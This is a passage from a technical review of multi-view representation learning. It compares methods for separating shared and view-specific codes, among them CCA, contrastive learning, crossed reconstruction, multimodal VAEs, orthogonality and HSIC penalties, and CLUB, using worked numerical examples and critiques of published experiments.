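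Suppose each pair consists of two people's drawings of the same digit, all ten digits are equally common, and the drawings are otherwise unrelated. The ratio is then 10 if the digits match and 0 if they don't, whatever the slant or thickness of either drawing. In a batch of 256 pairs, encoders that extract the digit narrow the partner down to about 26 candidates. The loss is then about log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, compared with 8 bits for guessing, and information about slant can't lower the loss further.

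The loss also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the views:

I(x_A; x_B) ≥ log N − L.

For the drawings, this is about 8 − 4.7 = 3.3 bits, which matches the true value of log₂ 10. The loss can't be negative, so a batch of 256 can't give a figure above 8 bits, which is one reason to use large batches.

Contrastive learning doesn't need covariance matrices, and it suits views of different types. CLIP uses it to train an image encoder and a text encoder on the matched image–caption pairs in a batch and all the mismatched ones. ImageBind extends the approach to six modalities, but pairs the other five only with images. According to Karakasis and Saad, modalities that were never paired in training still became aligned, as one would expect if the image encoder served as a common reference.

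Training does not strongly push an encoder to keep everything that the views share. If two continuous factors are shared exactly, either one is enough to identify the true partner in any finite batch, if the score is sharp enough. The encoder can then ignore the other factor with almost no increase in loss. Theorems that guarantee full recovery avoid this problem by letting the number of mismatched candidates go to infinity. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, in this limit, an encoder recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection when the same function generates both views. But their result requires the similarity used in the loss to match how the latent variables differ between the two views, and nobody can design that difference when the views come from existing recordings.

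Very flexible encoders can also memorise the training pairs. If both encoders give each pair its own well-separated code, the loss is close to zero even for random pairs. Like deep CCA, the method returns no view-specific factors.

### Reconstruction

Adding decoders that must reconstruct the observations can stop encoders from producing arbitrary codes. Deep canonically correlated autoencoders (DCCAE), by Wang and colleagues, maximise the deep CCA objective minus λ times the error of reconstructing each view from its own code. *Non-linear Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2018) credits the reconstruction terms with improving on deep CCA by restraining its flexibility. These terms rule out the code in which 998 samples have the value 0, since a decoder would have to return the same observation for all of them.

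However, reconstructing a view from its own "shared" code encourages *leakage*, because including view-specific information in the code can lower the error. The two stations show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each code is a single weighted sum. The total variance of view A is 19. If the code is s, the best reconstruction of view A is (s, 0), and the average squared error is 18. If the code is instead the leading principal component, which is almost entirely interference, the error is only 0.49. The leading components of the two views have a correlation of just 0.03, but they score better than s under DCCAE for any λ above about 0.03.

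*Crossed reconstruction* removes this incentive by taking the shared code from the other view. For two views, the loss is

‖x_A − w_A(f_B(x_B))‖² + ‖x_B − w_B(f_A(x_A))‖²,

averaged over the pairs, where w_A and w_B are the decoders. View B contains no information about z_A, so no code computed from it can reconstruct view A with an average error below 18. The code s reaches that minimum. The leading principal component of view B gives an error of 18.97, barely better than the 19 that comes from always guessing the mean. The interference has gone from being the most useful content of the code to being useless.

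With crossed reconstruction alone, a code with two outputs could still contain both s and z_B, because the decoder for view A would ignore z_B. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos therefore add a penalty on disagreement between the codes, which excludes z_B because it can't be computed from view A. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the networks fixed and computes a consensus code for each sample that is as close as possible to the codes from all the views, subject to the outputs being uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. It then holds the consensus codes fixed and trains the encoders to match them and the decoders to reconstruct each view from the other views' codes.

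Their theorem covers the version with exact agreement and unlimited data. It requires each view to determine s, but the view-specific factors need not be recoverable and may depend on s, as when a microphone distorts more for louder speakers. It also requires the average observation across all the views for each value of s to determine s. This last condition fails, for example, when two long recordings contain hiss with the same loudness but independent waveforms. Each recording determines the loudness, but the average waveform is zero at every loudness, so including the loudness in the code does not reduce the squared error.

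A large error is normal in crossed reconstruction, so a very small one can mean that the model has memorized the training samples. If the code is just an index of those samples, the decoders can look up each observation and reach zero error. For the two stations, a training error well below 18 could only come from fitting the particular samples.

The shared code alone can't reproduce a view in full. To reconstruct view A, a decoder can combine the shared code from view B with a view-specific code from view A. At the stations, s from B and z_A from A reconstruct x_A exactly. The shared code can't contain z_A because it comes from view B. But the view-specific code can contain s as well as z_A, so a separate constraint is needed to prevent this.

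### Combining views in multimodal variational autoencoders

The decoders above return a single reconstruction. A *variational autoencoder* instead has a decoder that returns a probability distribution over observations, and an encoder that returns a distribution q over codes. The decoder's distribution can represent some of the view-specific variation, so the code doesn't have to. For two views with a common code c, training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

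log p(x_A, x_B) ≥ E_q[log p(x_A | c) + log p(x_B | c)] − KL(q ‖ p(c)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of both views. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises differences between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior p(c), usually a standard Gaussian.

Ideally, q uses every available view and still works when some are missing. K views have 2^K possible subsets, too many to train an encoder for each when K is large. Multimodal variational autoencoders therefore train one encoder per view and combine their outputs.

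MVAE, by Wu and Goodman, multiplies the encoders' distributions together with the prior:

q(c | x_A, x_B) ∝ p(c) q_A(c | x_A) q_B(c | x_B).

MMVAE, by Shi and colleagues, averages them:

q(c | x_A, x_B) = ½ q_A(c | x_A) + ½ q_B(c | x_B).

Suppose c is a single number with a standard Gaussian prior, and both encoders return Gaussians with mean 2 and variance 0.5. When Gaussians are multiplied, their precisions (1/variance) add up, here to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. MVAE's combined distribution therefore has variance 0.2, and its mean is 1.6 because the prior pulls it toward 0. MMVAE's combined distribution has mean 2 and variance 0.5, the same as each encoder's, so a second view that agrees with the first doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

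If the encoders' means are 2 and −2, the product has mean 0 and variance 0.2, so it concentrates on values that both encoders gave low probability. The mixture has one peak at 2 and another at −2. A product also lets one overconfident encoder dominate, because it weights each encoder's mean by its precision. MoPoE-VAE, a later model by Sutter, Daunhawer and Vogt, combines the two approaches by averaging the products over all subsets of the views.

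The choice also affects leakage. MMVAE takes each code from one view and uses it to reconstruct both. Half of its reconstruction terms are therefore crossed, meaning that they reconstruct one view from the other's code, but the other half still encourage the code to keep view-specific content. When both views are present, MVAE's code always depends on the view being reconstructed, so none of its terms are crossed.

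All three models assume only that the views are independent given c. This assumption doesn't determine c, because a c that copies both observations in full also satisfies it. The main versions have no view-specific codes. Damianou and colleagues argue that such models must either leave out the view-specific variation or keep it in the common code, where it harms predictions of the other views. Wang and colleagues added view-specific codes to a related model and found that the model could then reconstruct each view from its own code without using the shared one.

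### The four procedures compared

| Procedure | Main assumptions | View-specific factors? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis | Linear mixtures; many more samples than measurements | Only indirectly, from the uncorrelated directions that remain | Misses nonlinear relationships; finds perfect correlations when samples are few |
| Deep canonical correlation analysis | Each view determines the shared factors; networks flexible enough to extract them but too limited to memorise | No | Manufactures agreement on the training pairs |
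| Contrastive learning | Correct pairs; many mismatched candidates; a similarity score suited to the data | No | Keeps only enough shared information to identify the partner |
| Reconstruction | Views independent given the shared factors; for crossed reconstruction, shared factors that affect the average observation | Only with an additional code for each view | Leakage when a view is reconstructed from its own shared code; with crossed reconstruction, loss of shared factors that don't affect the average |

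## Keeping shared information out of the view-specific part

Crossed reconstruction constrains only the shared code, so the view-specific code can still contain a copy of the shared factors. Methods therefore add a term that penalises shared information in the view-specific code. The simplest terms require the two codes to be orthogonal, and stronger ones require statistical independence.

### What orthogonality constrains

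Joint and individual variation explained (JIVE), which Eric Lock and colleagues introduced in 2013, is a linear method. It takes a data matrix for each view, with one row per measurement and one column per sample, and splits it into three parts:

X_A = J_A + U_A + noise,  X_B = J_B + U_B + noise.

Every row of the joint matrices J_A and J_B is a combination of the same few patterns across the samples, while the individual matrices U_A and U_B each have their own patterns. JIVE requires every joint pattern to be orthogonal to every individual one, which makes them uncorrelated if the data are centred. The original method doesn't require U_A and U_B to be orthogonal to each other, so a factor can appear in both.

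*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which JIVE leaves shared information in the individual part. The first view consists of four independent factors. The second view contains the first factor exactly, a noisy copy of the second with a correlation of 0.7, and noisy copies of the other two with correlations of 0.3. With one joint component, JIVE puts the first factor in the joint part and leaves the second entirely in the individual part, although the second view predicts 49% of its variance. With two joint components, the second factor stays in the individual part, and the extra component goes to the third factor, which has only a hundredth of the variance. The individual matrices can already reproduce the second factor exactly, so using the extra joint component elsewhere improves the least-squares fit more.

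Salzmann, Ek and colleagues (2010), in *Factorized Orthogonal Latent Spaces*, used a penalty that also covers the two view-specific codes. Let S, Z_A and Z_B be matrices that hold the codes, with one row per sample. The penalty is

‖SᵀZ_A‖² + ‖SᵀZ_B‖² + ‖Z_AᵀZ_B‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of SᵀZ_A is the inner product of one shared coordinate with one view-specific coordinate across the samples. If the codes are centred, that is their covariance times the number of samples. The last term makes it costly for both view-specific codes to contain the same factor.

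Shrinking the codes toward zero also lowers this penalty. If every view-specific coordinate becomes a hundred times smaller, the first two terms fall by a factor of 10,000, even though the code contains the same information. Salzmann and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the total variance of the codes close to that of the data.

Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, brought the idea to neural networks. They had labelled images from one domain, such as plain handwritten digits, and unlabelled images from another, such as digits on photographic backgrounds. They wanted a classifier that would work on the second domain. One encoder extracts a shared code from images of either domain, and each domain has a separate encoder for everything else. Their *difference loss* is

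‖S₁ᵀZ₁‖² + ‖S₂ᵀZ₂‖²,

where the subscripts stand for the two domains. There is no term for Z₁ and Z₂, and there couldn't be one of this form, because the images aren't paired.

The loss constrains pairs of coordinates across a batch, so it doesn't require the two code vectors of a single image to be orthogonal. As published, it also doesn't subtract the means, so each entry divided by the number of samples is the covariance plus the product of the means. Two coordinates with a covariance of 0.5 and means of 1 and −0.5 therefore incur no penalty.

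When Bousmalis and colleagues removed the difference loss, accuracy on the second domain fell in all four of their tests, by 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points. This is evidence that the loss helps the classifier, but it doesn't measure how much shared information leaks into the view-specific code. The classifier uses only the shared code, so a copy of that information in the view-specific code wouldn't affect it.

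Wang, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Canonical Correlation Analysis*, tried the same penalty in a variational autoencoder with shared and view-specific codes, and got better results from dropout. Dropout sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training, so the decoder can't depend on any one of them. They suggest that this also helps keep the model from ignoring its shared code. Their data were pairs of different images of the same digit, one rotated and one noisy. During training they tracked an orthogonality score,

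‖ZᵀS‖² / (‖Z‖² ‖S‖²),

and dropout lowered it for both views without any orthogonality penalty.

This score improves on the raw penalty because shrinking a code doesn't change it. The paper states that two nearly identical codes score 1, but this is true only if the codes are effectively one-dimensional. Two identical codes with 30 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance score 1/30. The score can therefore be low even when leakage is complete, and scores for codes with different numbers of coordinates aren't comparable.

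### A code that is orthogonal but still leaks

Suppose that s takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and that the view-specific code is s² − 2.5:

| s | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Product | −3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

Both variables have mean 0 and their products sum to 0, so the correlation and the orthogonality penalty are both zero. But the code determines the magnitude of s, though not its sign. Since s has 2 bits of entropy and the code removes 1, half of the shared information has leaked into the code.

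Replacing the penalty with a predictor may not reveal the leak. A predictor trained to minimise squared error learns the average of s for each value of the code. When the code is 1.5, s is equally likely to be −2 or 2, so the best prediction is 0. When the code is −1.5, the best prediction is again 0. The error is therefore 2.5, the variance of s, so even with a larger network or more data, the predictor does no better than one that ignores the code.

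A classifier that assigns a probability to each of the four values would detect the leak, because it would narrow them down to two. Predicting the code from s would also detect it, even with squared error, as long as the predictor is nonlinear.

The synthetic test in Salzmann and colleagues' paper has the same structure as this example. They drew 100 values of t uniformly between −1 and 1 and used sin(2πt) as the shared signal, with cos(π²t) and cos(√5πt) as the view-specific ones. They projected the signals into 20 dimensions per view and added noise, some of it common to both views. Canonical correlation analysis returned the shared signal along with the common noise and a spurious third signal, while their own method closely recovered all three original signals. The shared signal is uncorrelated with the view-specific ones because the sine is odd and the cosines are even. But it is not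 independent of them, because all three are functions of t, and the value of either cosine narrows down t, and therefore the sine, to a few possibilities. A method that required independence therefore could not have returned the answer they counted as correct.

Trained networks can also leak shared information in this way. Tello Ayala and colleagues trained two encoders on pairs of synthetic images and removed from the first encoder's output every linear direction whose canonical correlation with the second's output was at least 0.4. One factor in the first view had a correlation of 0.95 with its copy in the second. After the removal, a linear probe explained 5% of that factor's variance on average over five runs, but a quadratic probe explained 82%. The training label depended on the factor, so training may have favored keeping it in a form that linear removal misses. Their method is meant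 to remove only linear directions, and they don't claim that the remainder is independent.

Orthogonality is enough when the two centred codes are jointly Gaussian. Their mutual information is then

−½ Σ log₂(1 − ρ_k²),

where the ρ_k are the canonical correlations between them, and it is zero exactly when every correlation is zero. It isn't enough for each code to be Gaussian separately. Suppose that s is a standard Gaussian and that a fair coin decides whether the code is s or −s. The code is also a standard Gaussian and is uncorrelated with s, but it always has the same magnitude. Linear encoders turn jointly Gaussian data into jointly Gaussian codes, so an orthogonality constraint suits them. Nonlinear encoders usually don't, even if the data are Gaussian.

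### Kernel and distance measures

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, detects nonlinear dependence by comparing samples with one another:

1. For every pair of samples, compute how similar their shared codes are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the codes and σ is a bandwidth that the user sets.
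2. Do the same for the view-specific codes.
3. Centre each of the two similarity matrices, so that every row and column has mean 0.
4. Multiply the matrices entry by entry and average the result.

The average is large when samples with similar shared codes also have similar view-specific codes. If the similarity is the inner product, HSIC equals the sum of the squared covariances between the two codes. For centred codes, this is the orthogonality penalty up to a constant factor. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the codes are independent.

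HSIC with σ = 1 is about 0.056 for s and s² − 2.5, whereas 100 samples of two independent variables with the same distributions would give about 0.003 on average. Researchers can estimate this baseline by shuffling one of the codes many times and recomputing HSIC each time.

HSIC depends heavily on the bandwidth. With σ = 10, the kernel treats all four values of s as almost equally similar and behaves much like an inner product. HSIC falls to about 0.0000036, less than the 0.0000054 that 100 independent samples would give on average, so the test would probably miss the leak. HSIC also takes considerable computation, because doubling the batch quadruples the number of comparisons. Small batches take less computation, but the standard estimate is then biased upward, and random variation can hide a weak dependence. The method also becomes less sensitive in high dimensions, where the distances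 between samples tend to be nearly equal.

Distance correlation, which Gábor Székely, Maria Rizzo and Nail Bakirov introduced in 2007, follows similar steps but uses the distances themselves, so there is no bandwidth to choose. It ranges from 0 to 1 and, for variables with finite means, is zero only when they are independent. For s and s² − 2.5, it is about 0.43. In its general form, it also compares all pairs of samples. The standard estimate can be close to 1 even for independent codes if they have many dimensions and there are few samples. A bias-corrected version exists, but weak dependence between high-dimensional codes is still hard to detect.

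### Adversarial predictors

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *predictability minimisation*, from 1992, trains a predictor to guess each unit of a code from the other units, while the encoder learns to make the guesses fail. To separate a view-specific code from a shared one, training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the encoder fixed and train a predictor to estimate the shared code from the view-specific code.
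2. Hold the predictor fixed and change the encoder so that the predictor's error rises. A reconstruction term stops the encoder from simply discarding everything.

A *gradient reversal layer* combines the steps. It passes values to the predictor unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so one update improves the predictor and also makes the encoder's output harder to predict from. Bousmalis and colleagues used this layer with a classifier trained to identify an image's domain from the shared code. This addresses leakage in the opposite direction, by removing domain-specific information from the shared code. *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) argues that the orthogonality constraint used by Bousmalis and colleagues may be too weak to remove redundancy between the codes, and uses a domain classifier to enforce the separation instead.

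Adversarial training can handle large codes without comparing every pair of samples, but the result depends on what the predictor can detect. If the predictor is trained to estimate s with squared error, a code of s² − 2.5 already makes the predictor's error as large as possible, so the encoder receives no signal to remove the leaked information about s.

A classifier that distinguishes true pairs of codes from shuffled ones is a better choice. In the example, half of the shuffled pairs are impossible combinations, such as s = 2 with a code of −1.5. A good classifier labels these as shuffled and everything else as true, so it is right about 75% of the time when there are equal numbers of true and shuffled pairs. The best possible classifier beats 50% if and only if the codes are dependent.

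In practice, the predictor is never the best possible classifier. Each update to the encoder changes the predictor's task, so the predictor may need several updates to catch up. The two networks can also keep adjusting to each other without converging. If the predictor fails at the end of training, the encoder may only have put the information in a form that this predictor hasn't yet learned to decode.

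### Upper bounds on mutual information

Another option is to penalise the mutual information between the codes, but it is hard to compute for continuous variables. Contrastive learning provides a lower bound, but the true value can be large even when that bound is zero, so a penalty needs an upper bound.

Cheng and colleagues proposed one in 2020, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB). For a view-specific code z and a shared code s, it is

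E[log q(z | s)] over true pairs − E[log q(z | s)] over shuffled pairs,

where q(z | s) is a model of the probability density of z given s. If knowing s makes the true z much more likely than a random one, the difference is large. When q is the true conditional density, the difference is never below the mutual information.

The true density is unknown, so a network has to learn it. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *IndiSeek learns information-guided disentangled representations*, follow the usual practice of making q a Gaussian whose mean and variance come from a network. The difference is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, as the four-value example shows. If q models s given the code with the correct mean and variance, its mean is always 0, and its variance is 4 when the code is 1.5 and 1 when the code is −1.5. For true pairs, s² divided by the variance is always 1. For shuffled pairs,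 it averages (2.5/4 + 2.5/1)/2 ≈ 1.56. The estimate is half the difference between these values, about 0.28 in natural units or 0.41 bits, although the true mutual information is 1 bit. If q has a fixed variance, the estimate is zero, and the method misses the dependence just as the squared-error predictor does.

Gui and colleagues use q to model the view-specific code given the shared one, which does detect this leak. Because s determines the code exactly, the fitted variance can shrink toward zero, and the estimate then grows without limit. This is far above the true value of 1 bit, but it still pushes the encoder to remove the leak. Because q must also be updated as the codes change, their implementation makes five passes through the data to train q for every pass to train the encoder.

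### Independent codes with the wrong contents

Even a perfect measure of dependence would leave another problem. Suppose that two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, reach both recording stations, and station A also picks up local interference z_A. An encoder for view A could return

shared code = s₁,  view-specific code = (s₂, z_A).

The codes are independent and together reconstruct view A exactly. If the encoder for view B also returns s₁ as its shared code, the shared codes agree perfectly. But s₂ is shared information, and it is in the view-specific code. In the extreme case, the shared code is constant and the view-specific code contains the whole observation. This still satisfies the independence constraint, because a constant is independent of everything.

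Independence shows only that the codes don't overlap, so another constraint is needed to determine which information belongs in which code. Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning from a Causal Inference Perspective*, minimise the mutual information between two codes of a single modality and separately require one code to predict the label in the same way in every environment. This second requirement determines what each code contains. Domain Separation Networks instead use a loss that makes the shared codes of the two domains similar in distribution. Timilsina and colleagues' unpaired case with Gaussian factors showed that matching these distributions isn't always enough.

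With paired data, a more direct solution is to require the view-specific code for view A to be independent of view B itself, as Koukuntla and colleagues' SPLICE does. This requirement rules out the code (s₂, z_A), because s₂ influences view B, but allows z_A alone.

Gui and colleagues instead require view A's view-specific code to be independent of view B's shared code, which is usually much smaller than the observation. They use view B's shared code because view A's might also contain z_A, and requiring independence from it would then remove z_A from the view-specific code, where it belongs. The only view-specific information that view B's shared code could contain is z_B, which carries no information about view A, so requiring independence from it does no harm.

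Their experimental support for this choice is weak. On a dataset of video clips labelled by sentiment, accuracy was 70.1% with the other view's code and 69.6% without the switch, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.3 points. The approach also relies on view B's shared code being complete. If that code omits s₂, view A's view-specific code can keep s₂ without penalty. They learn the shared codes contrastively, which can leave out shared factors that aren't needed to identify the partner.

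Requiring independence from all of view B closes this gap, but dependence on a full image or recording is harder to estimate than dependence on a short code. This requirement also doesn't exclude the rotated displacement from the earlier test case, because z′ is independent of s and z_B and therefore of everything in view B.

### The IndiSeek simulations

IndiSeek, a method by Gui and colleagues, combines the CLUB penalty with a reconstruction error. The view-specific code must be independent of the other view's shared code, and it must reproduce the observation when combined with its own view's shared code. A weight λ on the reconstruction error balances the two aims.

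They compared it with two earlier methods in simulations with six input coordinates, where they knew which coordinates the view-specific code should use. FactorizedCL also uses CLUB, but replaces reconstruction with a contrastive loss. InfoDisen, their name for DisentangledSSL, penalises the inner product between the two code vectors of each sample. This penalty can be zero even when the two codes contain the same information. For example, if the shared code is (a, b), a view-specific code of (b, −a) has an inner product of zero with it for every sample.

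The two settings were as follows:

- **Setting 1.** All six coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. The shared code consists of nonlinear functions of the first two, so the view-specific code should depend only on the other four.
- **Setting 2.** Coordinates 1, 2, 5 and 6 are independent standard Gaussians. Coordinate 3 is 0.2 times the sum of the first two, and coordinate 4 is their product. The shared code consists of coordinates 1 and 2, so the view-specific code should depend only on coordinates 5 and 6.

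Coordinate 4 in the second setting is similar to s² − 2.5. It is uncorrelated with each of the first two coordinates but completely determined by them, so a linear constraint can't exclude it.

In each of 50 runs, the networks were trained on 10,000 samples, and then input coordinates were masked one at a time to measure how much the view-specific code changed. In both settings of the main comparison, the codes from the two rival methods depended noticeably on coordinates they should have ignored. IndiSeek's code depended on the correct four coordinates in Setting 1. In Setting 2, it depended much less than the rival codes on the shared and redundant coordinates, but the separation was not perfect.

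That comparison used λ = 0.1 for IndiSeek and InfoDisen and λ = 1 for FactorizedCL. In the appendix, which varies λ, the results are less one-sided. At λ = 0.01, FactorizedCL also succeeds in Setting 1. In Setting 2, with a small λ, it excludes coordinates 1 and 2 but keeps at least one of the two redundant coordinates, whereas IndiSeek at λ = 0.01 finds exactly the right pair. InfoDisen fails in both settings at every value tested. At λ = 10, which puts most of the weight on keeping information, any of the methods may retain features that depend on the shared ones. Variants with discrete view-specific coordinates, repeated ten times each, gave similar results.

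The simulations support the claim that an orthogonality penalty can miss nonlinear leakage. They are weaker evidence that IndiSeek would separate real views better than its rivals. IndiSeek's developers chose the settings and the tuning values, and they supplied the correct shared code, which nobody would have in practice. The simulations also included only one view, so they couldn't test whether using the other view's shared code helps.

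The way they measured dependence adds some uncertainty. According to the appendix, they drew each coordinate of the test inputs uniformly between −10 and 10, although they had trained the networks on standard Gaussians. Fewer than one such input in a thousand has all six coordinates between −3 and 3, where nearly all of the training data lie. In Setting 2, coordinate 4 is supposed to be the product of the first two, but these inputs also break that relation. A code equal to coordinate 5 plus the difference between coordinate 4 and that product would leak nothing on real samples, where the difference is always zero, but under this measure it would appear to depend on coordinates 1, 2 and 4. Directly estimating the mutual information between the codes on new samples from the original distribution would avoid both problems.

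IndiSeek also had the highest average accuracy on all five real datasets in the main benchmark, including 70.0% on the sentiment clips, compared with 67.1% and 67.5% for the rival methods. For each method, the paper reports the value of λ that gave the best accuracy. The classifiers received the shared and view-specific codes together, so a view-specific code that duplicated shared information would not necessarily have lowered accuracy.

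## Choosing dimensions and penalty weights, and detecting a failed separation

Most of these methods require the user to choose the number of coordinates in each code and the weight on each penalty before training. Poor choices can prevent the separation even when the data allow it.

If the shared code is too small, some shared factors won't fit, and they are either lost or end up in the view-specific codes. If it is too large, training may fill the spare coordinates with view-specific information or with nonlinear functions of shared factors the code already contains. If a view-specific code is too small, some of its information is lost or ends up in the shared code. If it is too large, it has room for a copy of the shared factors.

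### Choosing the sizes

The two recording stations show how to find both sizes. View A was (s + z_A, z_A), where s has variance 1 and z_A has variance 9. Suppose a decoder reconstructs view A from a shared code computed from view B and a view-specific code computed from view A, and everything is linear. The lowest possible squared errors are:

| Shared coordinates | No view-specific coordinates | One | Two |
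|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of errors measures cross-view prediction, since the decoder uses only view B. These errors stop falling after one shared coordinate, so the shared code needs one. With that size fixed, the error reaches zero with one view-specific coordinate, so that code needs one too. The shared size has to be chosen first because reconstruction error alone can't show how to divide the coordinates between the codes. Two view-specific coordinates and no shared code also give zero error.

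With real data, these errors have to be measured on held-out samples, because the training error usually keeps falling as the codes grow. The curves also flatten gradually, so a reasonable rule is to choose the smallest size beyond which any improvement is within the variation between training runs. Looking at each measurement separately helps, since s accounts for only 5% of the variance of view A but 10% of the variance of its first sensor. This rule gives the number of coordinates, which can exceed the number of factors. For example, an angle is one factor but may need two coordinates.

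*MultiLoReFT* (Tonekaboni, Schuster and Uhler, 2026) sets the size of each code during training. It takes the outputs of two pretrained networks, one per view, and learns a projection matrix for each code, starting with many more coordinates than it should need. After 50 passes through the data, it begins to remove directions with small singular values from the projection matrices, at most 10% at a time and only while the held-out contrastive loss stays within 1% of its best value.

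Pruning was tested in a simulation with two shared factors and two factors specific to each view, where guessing any of the labels gives 25% accuracy. A linear classifier predicted view A's own label from the shared code with 58% accuracy without pruning and 38% with it. Accuracy for the shared label from view B's view-specific code was 90% without pruning and 62% with it.

Pruning reduced leakage, but the final code sizes don't support the claim that the method reliably identifies the rank of each kind of information. The codes shrank from 10 coordinates each to averages of 4.6 for the shared code and 4.3 and 5.0 for the two view-specific codes, although the data had only two shared factors and two specific to each view. Each view was a linear mixture of four factors, yet its shared and view-specific codes together had about nine coordinates.

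### How much information to give up

Even with suitable sizes, the penalty weights determine how much information a method gives up to reduce leakage. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data*, analyse this trade-off for DisentangledSSL, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. It trains in two steps, described here for view A:

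1. Learn a shared code C_A that maximises I(C_A; x_B) − β I(C_A; x_A | x_B). The first term rewards information about view B. The second penalises information about view A that view B doesn't contain.
2. Hold the shared codes fixed and learn a view-specific code Z_A that maximises I(Z_A, C_B; x_A) − λ I(Z_A; C_A). The first term rewards Z_A for completing the description of view A when combined with B's shared code. The second penalises overlap with A's shared code.

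In practice, contrastive losses replace the rewards. The penalty in step 1 becomes a measure of how much the two encoders disagree, and the penalty in step 2 becomes an orthogonality loss, which can miss nonlinear leakage.

The ideal result of step 1 is the *minimum necessary information* point, where

I(C_A; x_B) = I(C_A; x_A) = I(x_A; x_B).

The code then contains all the information view A has about view B and nothing else. In the earlier example, where the two views are the coin flips (A, B) and (A, C), a code consisting of the shared flip A reaches this point. Wang and colleagues prove that when the point is attainable, step 1 reaches it for any positive β.

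But the point can be reached only if Gács and Körner's common information equals the mutual information, and noise in the recordings alone usually prevents this. Wang and colleagues give the example of a drug's molecular structure paired with images of treated cells. The structure fully determines how the drug works, but the images reveal it only in part. The images also show the states of healthy cells, while the structure indicates only that the drug does not affect them.

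The two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.5 show what β does in such a case. They have 0.21 bits of mutual information, but every value of X gives a slightly different prediction for Y, so a code that keeps all 0.21 bits has to record X exactly, which takes infinitely many bits. The best code is X plus noise, and X contributes a fraction 1 − 3β of its variance:

| β | Bits about X | Bits about Y |
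|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.53 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 1/3 or more | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.01, the code keeps nearly all the information about Y, but 92% of what it contains is irrelevant to Y. When β is 1/3 or higher, the best code is empty. For a general correlation ρ, this threshold is ρ²/(1 − ρ²), which is about 4.3 when ρ = 0.9. A single value of β can therefore keep a strongly shared factor and erase a weakly shared one.

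Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with added noise. As β rose, the shared code became worse at predicting the view-specific labels, but also the shared label. A moderate penalty can still help. When they used the shared codes to find which molecule had produced a given cell image, the right molecule was among the top 30 candidates 22.8% of the time with a tuned β and 20.2% with β = 0. On a second dataset, which used gene expression, the figures were 30.8% and 29.7%.

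One way to choose the weights is to raise each from zero and track two measurements on held-out data, one of leakage and one of useful information retained. For β, leakage is how much view-specific information the shared code contains, and retention is how well that code predicts the other view. For λ, leakage is how well the view-specific code predicts the other view, and retention is how well it reconstructs its own view when combined with the other view's shared code. If leakage falls to the level of shuffled pairs before any useful information is lost, the weight at which this happens is a good choice. The Gaussian pair has no such value of β, so the choice depends on whether losing shared information or leaving view-specific information in the shared code would do more harm.

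Tonekaboni and colleagues set the weights automatically during training so that the gradients of all the losses have similar sizes. In the simulation above, the shared code predicted view A's own label with 38% accuracy under this rule and 82% accuracy with fixed weights. The rule is convenient, but there is no particular reason why equal gradients should give the right balance between leakage and lost information.

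### View-specific variation that drowns the shared signal

In molecular biology, one view may have thousands of measurements and another hundreds of thousands, most of them unrelated to what the views share. In *Disentangling shared and private latent factors in multimodal Variational Autoencoders*, Märtens and Yau (2024) gave separate shared and view-specific codes to each of the multimodal variational autoencoders described earlier, then studied how such data affect them.

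Suppose view A's view-specific code is full and the shared code has one spare coordinate. That coordinate could hold either a leftover view-specific factor that drives 200 of A's measurements or a shared factor that drives 20 measurements in each view. Each measurement has variance 1, and the factor behind it explains half of that. The view-specific factor would lower view A's error by 100 and leave view B's unchanged, while the shared factor would lower each view's error by 10. If both errors have equal weight, minimizing their total puts the view-specific factor in the shared code, because it lowers the total by 100 rather than 20. If that factor drove only 30 measurements, it would lower the total by only 15, and the coordinate would hold the shared factor instead.

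In Märtens and Yau's synthetic tests, every model became worse at predicting one view from the other as the number of view-specific measurements grew. MMVAE and MoPoE-VAE, which include cross-view reconstruction in their training objectives, consistently did better than MVAE, which doesn't.

The factors behind real molecular data are unknown, so Märtens and Yau used external labels or biomarkers to select measurements that should reflect the same biological process in both views. They then mixed these with other measurements in controlled proportions. They report that experiments on several such datasets support their findings. The other measurements may have shared factors of their own, so these tests show only whether a model finds the selected process.

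When this failure occurs, the model reconstructs each view well from its own codes but predicts one view poorly from the other. Märtens and Yau's remedy, MMVAE++, trains the shared encoder only on cross-view reconstruction. The decoder can still use the shared code to reconstruct the same view, but the gradient from that reconstruction doesn't reach the shared encoder. In the example, this would favor the shared factor, 10 to 0. Dividing each view's error by its number of measurements would not have the same effect, because the 200 measurements and the 20 belong to the same view and would be scaled equally. MMVAE++ also lost accuracy as the number of view-specific measurements increased, but much less than the other models.

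### A view-specific code that absorbs everything

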